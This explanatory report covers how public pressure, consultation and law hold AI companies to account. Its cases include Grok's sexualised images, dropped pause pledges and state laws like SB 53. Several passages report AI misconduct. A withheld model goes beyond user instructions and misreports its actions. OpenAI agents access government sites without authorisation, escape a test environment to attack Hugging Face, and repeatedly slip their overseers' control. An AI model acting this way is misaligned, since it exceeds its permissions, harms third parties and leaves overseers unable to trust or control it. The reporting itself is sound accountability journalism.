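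The recommendations of Meta's Oversight Board have sometimes achieved more than its rulings. In February 2024 the Board agreed with Meta that a misleadingly edited video of President Biden could stay up, so the binding part of its decision changed nothing. But it also called Meta's policy on manipulated media incoherent. Two months later Meta announced it would label a much wider range of AI-generated content, and credited the Board's advice.

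Meta chose many of the Oversight Board's first members and is still the only contributor to the trust that pays for it, though the Board now recruits its own members. A founding member argues in Just Security that Meta's money hasn't compromised the Board's independence, but would prefer a fund that the whole industry pays into. The member also says the Board should tell the civil society groups and communities that contribute to its work whether Meta acted on the resulting recommendations and, if not, why.

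A similar board for chatbots would have a harder job. The Board reviews public posts that stay the same while it considers them, whereas a chatbot gives its answers in private, and a fault in the model may affect thousands of conversations that nobody appeals. A ruling that one answer about warfarin was unacceptable would achieve little unless the developer also had to correct similar answers. The Just Security article also concludes that a body which acts only after harm has occurred is too slow for AI. It proposes giving such boards a mandate to issue guidance on emerging risks.

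### Complaints, flaw reports and incident databases

Most users who want to report a bad answer to the developer have a thumbs-down button or a report form. The company may count the report, pass it to a team that investigates faults, or use it to train the next model, but the user seldom learns which. A button press doesn't show whether the answer was dangerous or just dull. Such ratings also helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

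Researchers who find a flaw are in a stronger position, because coordinated disclosure gives the developer a reason to reply before they publish, although it doesn't require a reply. The shared report form that Longpre and colleagues proposed would make coordinated disclosure easier for people outside universities, but it wouldn't require developers to reply either.

Incident databases collect reports of harms that have already become public. The best known, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and was inspired by the shared accident records that helped make flying safer. People submit news articles and other reports, and editors group those about the same event. A developer planning a medical chatbot can look up what went wrong with earlier ones. The woman in the warfarin case would probably appear there only because her son posted the conversation and a newspaper reported it. If she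 had recovered at home and told nobody, the database would have no record of her case for developers to learn from.

A database like this also can't show how common a fault is, because it doesn't include the conversations that went well. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, call such databases piecemeal. Only companies have the full logs of users' conversations with their models and the internal reports of safety incidents.

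Companies publish little research based on those records. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems in real use, such as medical advice, persuasion or misinformation. The team found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so it will have missed some. It recommends giving outside researchers structured access to the records, probably with legal protection for companies, since the records could become evidence in a lawsuit.

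A few places now require developers to report some of the most serious incidents to officials, but one person's complaint about a wrong answer will rarely qualify. Users who report a harmful answer could reasonably expect a prompt acknowledgement, like the one OpenAI promises employees who report misconduct.

### Does consultation do more for the company than for the public?

Critics of consultation say it makes a company's decisions look legitimate without giving anyone else power over them. A developer can survey a thousand people, adopt the suggestions it likes, and announce that the public helped to write its rules. OpenAI says that greater legitimacy was a key goal of its survey, and concedes that a process with so many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy. Consultation also takes up the time of campaigners and patients' groups, who might have achieved more by going to the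 press.

The main argument for consulting people early is that those who will use a system or be affected by it notice things its designers don't. Kallina and colleagues cite research on machine learning in hospitals, which found that most problems after introduction came from a poor fit with clinicians' needs and ways of working. Clinicians could have pointed out much of this at the start, when the design was easy to change. Meta might not have had to withdraw its Instagram tagging feature if it had asked the actors' union about it before the launch.

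An early warning helps only if someone acts on it, however, as OpenAI's overruled testers and Kallina's interviewee found.

The critics are right about legitimacy, but that isn't a reason to stop consulting. A survey can improve a chatbot's answers about medicines even if the respondents have no power. If the company never asked whether the chatbot should give such advice, or had already decided that it would, the survey can't settle that question.

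Companies could answer part of the criticism without giving up control by saying at the outset which decisions are still open, publishing the comments, and explaining why they rejected the main objections. American federal agencies generally have to do something similar when they make rules. They publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones, though commenters don't get a vote. A court can strike down a rule if the agency fails to respond, whereas OpenAI can ignore a good objection to its Model Spec without that risk.

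## When does public pressure fail?

A company may refuse to act on criticism of a product already on sale, withdraw a promise that has become expensive to keep, or use lawyers and political money against its critics.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

Elon Musk's company xAI developed the chatbot Grok and, in January 2026, also owned the social network X, where Grok had a public account. Users could reply to someone's photograph with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

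Outsiders had warned about this long before. In May 2025, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026), Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, pointed out that Grok would respond to requests like "take off her clothes". That summer xAI added a "spicy mode" to Grok's app. In late December X introduced an image-editing button, and on 31 December Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

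Requests then surged. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, put the number at just over three million, using a broader definition that included men, children and anyone in swimwear.

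The center also estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It based this estimate on 101 pictures found in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Some of the pictures also might not meet a legal definition of child abuse material.

| Date in 2026 | What governments did | What X and xAI did |
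|---|---|---|
| 2–3 January | French ministers reported X to prosecutors, and India gave it 72 hours to report on its corrective measures | X warned users that they would face consequences for making illegal images |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, told X to explain itself by 9 January | |
| 8–9 January | | X limited image generation mainly to paying users, and replied to Ofcom |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok | |
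| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's governor and attorney general demanded answers | X announced restrictions for all users |
| 16 January | California ordered xAI to stop | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened an investigation | |

The company's early responses were mostly dismissive. Musk replied to comments about the pictures with laughing emojis, according to Reuters' *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk's climbdown* (2026). *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that the Grok account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". But X's own statement that day put the responsibility on users. When Malaysia's regulator demanded stronger safeguards, X described how people could report images and didn't address the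 risks in the tool's design, according to Bernama, the Malaysian news agency.

Limiting the service to paying users sharply cut the number of images but didn't end the controversy. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called it "insulting" to leave the service open to anyone who paid. NPR found that non-subscribers could still make a few requests for such images before X asked them to subscribe for $8 a month.

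On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", and Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirmed that this applied to subscribers too. X also said it would block users from generating such images wherever they were illegal, but did not name those places. The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* reported that Malaysia later lifted its block after X confirmed it had put safeguards in place.

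### What users could still do

The new restrictions limited Grok's public account much more than its separate app and website, which continued to produce sexual images in private. Conger and colleagues found that the public account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

According to Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, the European non-profit AI Forensics looked at 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This finding doesn't show how many of the pictures were of real people. The researchers also found that users could get around the restrictions by going to Grok's website.

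Nine reporters ran a more direct test for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and told Grok that the person in the picture hadn't agreed to any changes. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 in late January. In 17 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could be chance.

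The reporters gave nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. Musk had complained that governments were singling out his company when other firms' image tools could also undress people. A December report in Wired supported his claim about the tools, finding that users were getting Google's and OpenAI's to put real women in bikinis. But the Reuters test suggests that xAI's rivals had at least tried to prevent this, and neither Google nor OpenAI was automatically publishing the results on a social network.

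### What did criticism achieve before the legal threats?

Criticism alone seems to have achieved very little. The best evidence is that xAI made Grok more permissive in the seven months after Koltai's warning, when no regulator was publicly pressing the company about these images. The January outcry is a poor test because France and India acted within about three days of the surge. In that time, X offered little more than a post from the chatbot's account and a warning to users.

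Both real restrictions closely followed legal pressure. X introduced the limit to paying users around Ofcom's deadline, and the wider restrictions two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Kendall credited Britain's Online Safety Act, under which Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block its site. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but her account is more believable because the company blocked some images only where they were illegal.

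Legal risk doesn't fully explain X's decision to restrict the public account. X restricted it everywhere, including in the United States, where Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) found that the government had intervened little. Regulators also got much of their information from journalists and campaigners. Ofcom opened its case after "widespread reports", and its chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that Ofcom didn't know what Grok had actually done until the investigation.

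### Ofcom's unfinished investigation

Kendall said in January that Ofcom's investigation must not take "months and months". It was still open in the autumn.

Part of the difficulty is the law's scope. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act mostly regulates search engines, pornography sites and services where users share material with each other. If a chatbot makes a picture in a private conversation without searching the internet, the Act generally doesn't apply unless the picture is pornographic. Ofcom could therefore investigate what X did about images on its network, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. X had fixed the part of the problem that Ofcom could investigate and left much of the rest. The law may not have been the reason, since the images Ofcom could investigate were also the ones the public could see.

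The one concrete result reported in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, is that X closed a gap that sometimes let accounts without a confirmed adult age see pornography. X did so as soon as Ofcom raised the problem, but Ofcom acknowledged that it was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside its questions about child protection duties, without reaching any findings, to concentrate on illegal content. As of that update, it had not issued even a provisional decision on illegal content, and X will have the right to reply before a final one.

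Cheshire nevertheless told MPs six days later that X was a good early example of a company that "has changed". He may be right about its public account. Ofcom hasn't yet said whether X broke the law, which a company considering a similar feature would want to know.

The European investigation was also unresolved on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) reviewed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. European law requires X to assess the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Outsiders could have noticed Grok's absence from the reports, but they could not have checked the size of the safety team.

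### Promises to pause

Resistance like xAI's is at least easy to recognise, but a company can break a promise about its future conduct without changing anything a customer would notice.

Several developers once promised to stop building more powerful models if they couldn't make them safe. Anthropic made such a commitment in the older version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

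Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy on 24 February. In a statement reproduced by Firstpost, the company confirmed that it would "no longer abide by" the pledge and blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, conditions that Anthropic itself assesses.

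The other three companies made different changes:

- **OpenAI** said in 2023 that it would stop developing a model if the risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, "we may adjust our requirements".
- **Google DeepMind** said in 2024 that if a model was becoming dangerous before protections were ready, it would put the work on hold or take other precautions. In 2025 it added that its own adoption of these measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.
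- **Meta** said in early 2025 that it would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers list it among the four companies that have since weakened or voided their pledges to pause.

These changes aren't equally serious. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows its exception only after the company confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment publicly, and judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the clause anyway. But an outsider could at least notice if OpenAI used it without an announcement, whereas Anthropic no longer makes its old promise at all.

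### "If competitors are blazing ahead"

The companies' main argument is that one developer can't make the world safer by stopping alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an Anthropic executive's remark to Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". If the most careful company pauses and the others don't, less careful companies will build the most advanced models, and the careful one will lose the revenue and influence it could have used to press for better rules.

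The institute's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" and said they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Competition between AI companies was predictable, and a pledge to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. A company that drops its pledge because of competition therefore removes it in the situation it was meant for. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said that companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

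I find neither side's case complete, a reader might say, and the disagreement partly turns on what the pledge was for.

Competition is a strong argument for dropping the pause commitment if Anthropic meant it to reduce danger directly, because one company's pause might change little. But if the commitment was meant to show rivals and governments that a leading developer could bind itself, dropping it did damage even if a pause would have been futile.

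If every company promises to pause only if its rivals do, a single holdout releases them all. The condition is reasonable in principle, since no company wants to stop alone. The institute noted that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no safety framework, which made each of them a possible holdout.

People also disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. One defender, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The defender also admitted that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A critic who replied on the discussion site LessWrong said that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times.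 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

Anthropic reversed its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 within about a day of criticism, but in July the institute was still asking the company to restore the pledge. Nobody could show a customer a worse answer or a damaged photograph that resulted from the new policy. Anthropic also faced little penalty on the scorecard, since its overall grade, which covers many other things, stayed the same.

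### The White House commitments

Companies can also technically keep a promise while doing little. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated material. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

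In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke the commitments down into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, averaging 17%.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, since it may guard its models well without saying so. But a company that wants credit for a public promise should be able to offer some evidence of keeping it. The commitments didn't require such evidence, and they were worded so loosely that the researchers had to decide for themselves what would count as keeping them.

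The companies had also made their promises to an administration that left office in January 2025, so what Bovens calls the forum no longer existed. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day, and his administration showed little interest in checking whether companies were honouring the earlier commitments. That left academics to check, and they could publish a score but could not demand anything from the companies.

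### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Criticism also becomes weaker if it is expensive to make. In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to become a more conventional business. Its lawyers sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to organisations that weren't part of the case. NBC News counted at least seven non-profit critics of OpenAI among the recipients, including the Future of Life Institute, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

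Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena from OpenAI at home in August as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about California's SB 53, which Encode was supporting, and information about Musk. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for records of his group's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees. He also said the subpoena made it difficult for the group to get insurance.

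Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas by saying that several groups had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with him. He also called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and pointed out that Encode had filed a court brief on Musk's side. Encode and the Midas Project both said that Musk didn't fund them.

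Kwon's explanation is partly reasonable, since a company in a lawsuit can fairly ask whether its opponent is secretly financing its critics. It is much harder to see why finding out required messages about a state safety bill, or a list of the journalists a critic had talked to. Even Joshua Achiam, who led part of OpenAI's safety work as its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

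The subpoenas didn't silence the groups that spoke about them. Encode refused to hand over the messages, California passed SB 53, and the Future of Life Institute went on grading OpenAI. Publicity may even have helped the groups. But a large company can absorb legal costs that would take up much of a small charity's annual budget. And any groups that decided to avoid discussing OpenAI wouldn't have announced it.

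Musk's companies have also taken critics to court. Conger and colleagues note that he sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after it published research showing a rise in hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the center produced its estimate of Grok's images.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Critics who can't persuade a company often turn to legislators, and AI companies and their investors have spent heavily to influence who gets elected. The largest effort was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife promised $50 million.

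Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the group spent tens of millions of dollars on the primaries. One of its main targets was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. He lost his primary for Congress. The money may not have decided the result, but other politicians could still conclude that supporting AI regulation attracts a well-funded opponent.

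The industry's money went to both sides. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports pro-regulation candidates. Several OpenAI employees together donated more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, less than a hundredth of what Brockman and his wife had already given.

Leading the Future then became a liability for people connected with it. OpenAI announced in June that Brockman was acting in a personal capacity. About 100 Democratic campaign workers signed a letter urging party leaders to refuse the group's money. At the end of September the New York Times reported that Brockman wouldn't pay the second half of what he had promised. He had told colleagues that he felt "terrible" about the distraction for people at OpenAI.

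The backlash therefore got a result, but not all of it can have contributed. Brockman wrote that message in June, before the news of his employees' donations in July and the campaign workers' letter, so neither of those can have prompted it. Discontent inside OpenAI is a better explanation, since it is the one he gave. Andreessen Horowitz has no staff of AI safety researchers who could apply the same pressure. Brockman also stopped only after spending $25 million, when much of the primary season was over.

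### What the failures have in common

The successful campaigns had several advantages that these cases lacked. People could see the harm, customers could leave, and the company could fix the problem cheaply. The critics were organised, and the company valued its reputation with them or with people they could influence. The table applies these conditions to five cases, and some entries are matters of judgement.

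| Case | Visible harm | Customers who could leave | Cheap fix | Organised critics | Reputation the company valued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram photo tagging | Yes | Yes, by opting out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Withdrawn in about three days |
| Google Search in schools | Yes | Not easily | No | Yes | To some extent | Mostly unchanged |
| Grok's images | Yes | Yes, but the victims often weren't Grok's users | Technically | Yes | Apparently not | Partly fixed, after legal threats |
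| Pledges to pause | No | Yes, but with little reason to | No | A small expert group | Yes | Not restored |
| Brockman's donations | Yes | Not relevant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Second half withheld |

Grok is the most informative case because it closely resembled Instagram's tagging feature. Both let strangers make pictures of people without their consent, and both had large, well-organised opponents. Grok did far more harm, yet Meta acted faster. Visible harm and organised critics evidently aren't enough to make a company act quickly.

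One difference is that people could withdraw their photographs from Meta's feature by opting out, whereas a woman who closed her X account could still find that someone had uploaded her picture to Grok. The users making the images were getting what they wanted, so they had little reason to leave. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and they may not have been the cause, but X was clearly not losing its audience. When Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, each cut off a whole country's users at once, which dissatisfied customers hadn't done.

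The other difference is that xAI seems to care less about its reputation. There is evidence for this apart from its ignoring critics in January, which would be circular to cite. It came near the bottom of the transparency index the month before, and it later declined to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. It answered detailed questions from Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies". xAI sells Grok partly as outspoken and permissive, so disapproval from newspapers and safety researchers may do it little harm with the customers it wants.

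Meta may also have withdrawn the tagging feature so quickly because, by July, it had seen regulators on several continents investigate its rival X over unwanted images of real people. If so, the threat of legal action was partly responsible for an apparently voluntary decision.

Some conditions matter more than others, but five cases chosen after their outcomes were known can't show exactly how much each one matters. How much a company must give up to comply again seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic plainly values its reputation for safety, but that wasn't enough to make it keep a promise that might have required it to stop competing. Critics of the pause pledges also had to ask people to care about a harm that hadn't happened yet and had no identifiable victims.

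## What does law add, and where does it still depend on public scrutiny?

xAI paid little attention to months of warnings about Grok, but X restricted the chatbot's public account two days after Ofcom opened an investigation. A regulator can influence a company that doesn't care what its critics think, because it has powers they lack.

| Power | Outsiders using informal pressure | Officials and courts using law |
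|---|---|---|
| Compelling information | Can ask questions and publicise a refusal | Can demand records and penalise a refusal |
| Setting a common minimum | Can grade companies on the same criteria | Can require every company covered to meet them |
| Verifying claims | Can test products on sale, but need an invitation to see more | Can inspect a company or make it hire an auditor |
| Punishing | Can cost a company customers, staff or its good name | Can fine it or order it to stop |
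| Compensating | Can urge a company to pay its victims | Can order it to pay |

A shared legal minimum standard matters most when being careful could put a developer behind its rivals. Developers justified weakening their pledges to pause by saying that rivals might not stop. A common rule removes that excuse, at least among the companies it covers.

Outsiders are least able to help when someone who was harmed needs compensation. In the warfarin case, a newspaper story might get the chatbot fixed within a week, but the woman would probably need to sue, or threaten to, before anyone paid for her treatment.

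### A launch that OpenAI chose to stop

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised concerns and that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reported that in tests the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. A week earlier OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that some of its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation.

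The decision fits OpenAI's promise, made after GPT-4o's flattery, that bad behaviour could block a launch. It also came at a convenient time, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But OpenAI's annual developer conference was the same day as that meeting, and a company would normally want a new model to show there.

Outsiders could welcome OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but couldn't assess it, because they didn't know what standard OpenAI had set or how far the model fell short of it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University said such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared OpenAI to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail. An American carmaker that discovers such a defect in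 cars it has sold must tell the safety regulator and recall the cars, and the regulator can order a recall if the company refuses.

OpenAI had no comparable duty. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it requires a developer to publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model. A company that cancels a launch doesn't have to publish one, even if its staff keep using the model. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to hold the model back only if the company's own safety framework called for it. The law requires these frameworks to cover catastrophic risks, and a model that oversteps its instructions may not pose one.

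MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes an earlier version of the state's RAISE Act, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Officials could have asked to see the reasoning behind that judgement. The final Act dropped the ban.

### What the laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the most advanced AI models. The table below is based on the legal texts. The state texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The fines for New York and Illinois come from summaries by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, and the law firm Latham & Watkins,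 in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
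| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, with reasons for any major change; a report on each new model, including risk tests | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the code, shortened safety documents where needed |
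| What goes only to officials | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | As in California | As in California | Technical records on request; under the code, full frameworks and model reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year | Not required by the Act; the code usually expects outside evaluators |
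| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours. The three states' laws also share the narrow definition of catastrophic risk (over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) that limits California's whistleblower protections, so they don't cover bad advice about warfarin. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes large-scale harm to public health, but one dangerous drug interaction might not meet it either.

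SB 53's main achievement is to make some voluntary commitments enforceable. Before 2026, a company that ignored its safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. Now a large developer has to publish a framework and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't, or if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 may also make it riskier for a developer to keep quiet about restrictions, as Anthropic could have done with Claude Fable 5. The law requires the report on each new model to list any "generally applicable restrictions" on its use. That might cover hidden limits like Fable's, though a company could argue that quietly giving worse answers doesn't restrict anyone's use. But the law only requires disclosure, and it was outside critics who persuaded Anthropic to make the limits visible.

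The American fines are small for the companies they target. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million. A $1 million fine could still hurt the company indirectly, since a finding that it broke its own safety rules would help anyone suing it.

### What only officials see

California's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports or the summaries of risks from internal use that go to the Office of Emergency Services under SB 53. From January 2027 the office must report on incidents each year to the legislature and governor, but it has to combine the information and remove anything that identifies a company. New York's first report of this kind is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

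There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. An account of how an agent got past a company's monitoring could help someone else do it, and companies may write more frankly for officials than for the press. But secrecy also prevents journalists from finding out which developer had an incident, and groups that publish scorecards from comparing developers' records.

Officials may not hear about much either, because few events count as a "critical safety incident". Most categories in the definition require death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The company therefore had to report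 the attack only if it met the test for deception, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. The public has no right to know whether OpenAI filed a report.

Companies can also redact parts of the documents they publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later check whether the redactions were justified.

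Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The company must let the auditor see unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees all the unredacted documents.

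The developer chooses and pays this auditor. The Act forbids either to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the auditor depends on the developer for next year's work, unlike the randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat. The audit also examines only whether the developer met the Act's requirements, including following its own framework, not whether that framework is strict enough.

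### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, used much older laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its cover the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community relies on, such as clean air or safe roads. The state can ask a court to end a nuisance without waiting for a victim to sue.

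The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and left out safeguards it uses in its public products. Hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that OpenAI had misled people by saying it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

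The claim about misleading statements shows how an ordinary consumer law can give legal weight to a voluntary promise. OpenAI chose to describe its testing as closely supervised, and it may have to defend that description in court.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The complaint also seeks civil penalties. The remedies named in the complaint's title don't include damages, so Hugging Face would probably have to sue separately for compensation.

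OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since the attack the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and worked constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI is citing its cooperation with outside reviewers as evidence of responsible behavior. By early December the case had barely begun, and no court had decided whether the allegations were true or whether nuisance law covers AI agents that escape from a test.

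The state and OpenAI are also arguing about documents. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. The state says that by mid-November its subpoenas had produced only some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. METR's investigators had received far more without any legal powers.

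OpenAI had good reason to give more information to METR than to the state, because it could partly control METR's inquiry, while anything it gives the state may become evidence against it. But the terms of METR's inquiry were too narrow for it to establish how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The legal process has been slower so far, but OpenAI doesn't control its direction, and the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over more.

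Other suits do seek compensation. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida asked for damages in June, along with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Individuals can sue too, as Adam Raine's family did. The woman in the warfarin case would probably have to show that the product's answer caused her bleeding, and that either the product was defective or the developer had been careless. Her son's copy of the conversation and the pharmacist's 200 test questions would be important evidence.

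### Slow courts and unpaid fines

Nuisance cases can take decades. In California, local governments began suing lead paint makers in 2000, and the companies agreed to pay $305 million in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order sooner if the danger seems urgent enough, but OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved in the Hugging Face attack long before a final judgment.

Even when a case ends in a fine, the company may not pay it. On 6 October 2026 Ofcom, which was still investigating X over Grok's images, wrote to a House of Lords committee about its powers under the Online Safety Act. Griffiths (2026) reported in the letter, *Online Safety Act*, that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Only two of the providers had paid, a combined £135,000, or less than 2% of the total.

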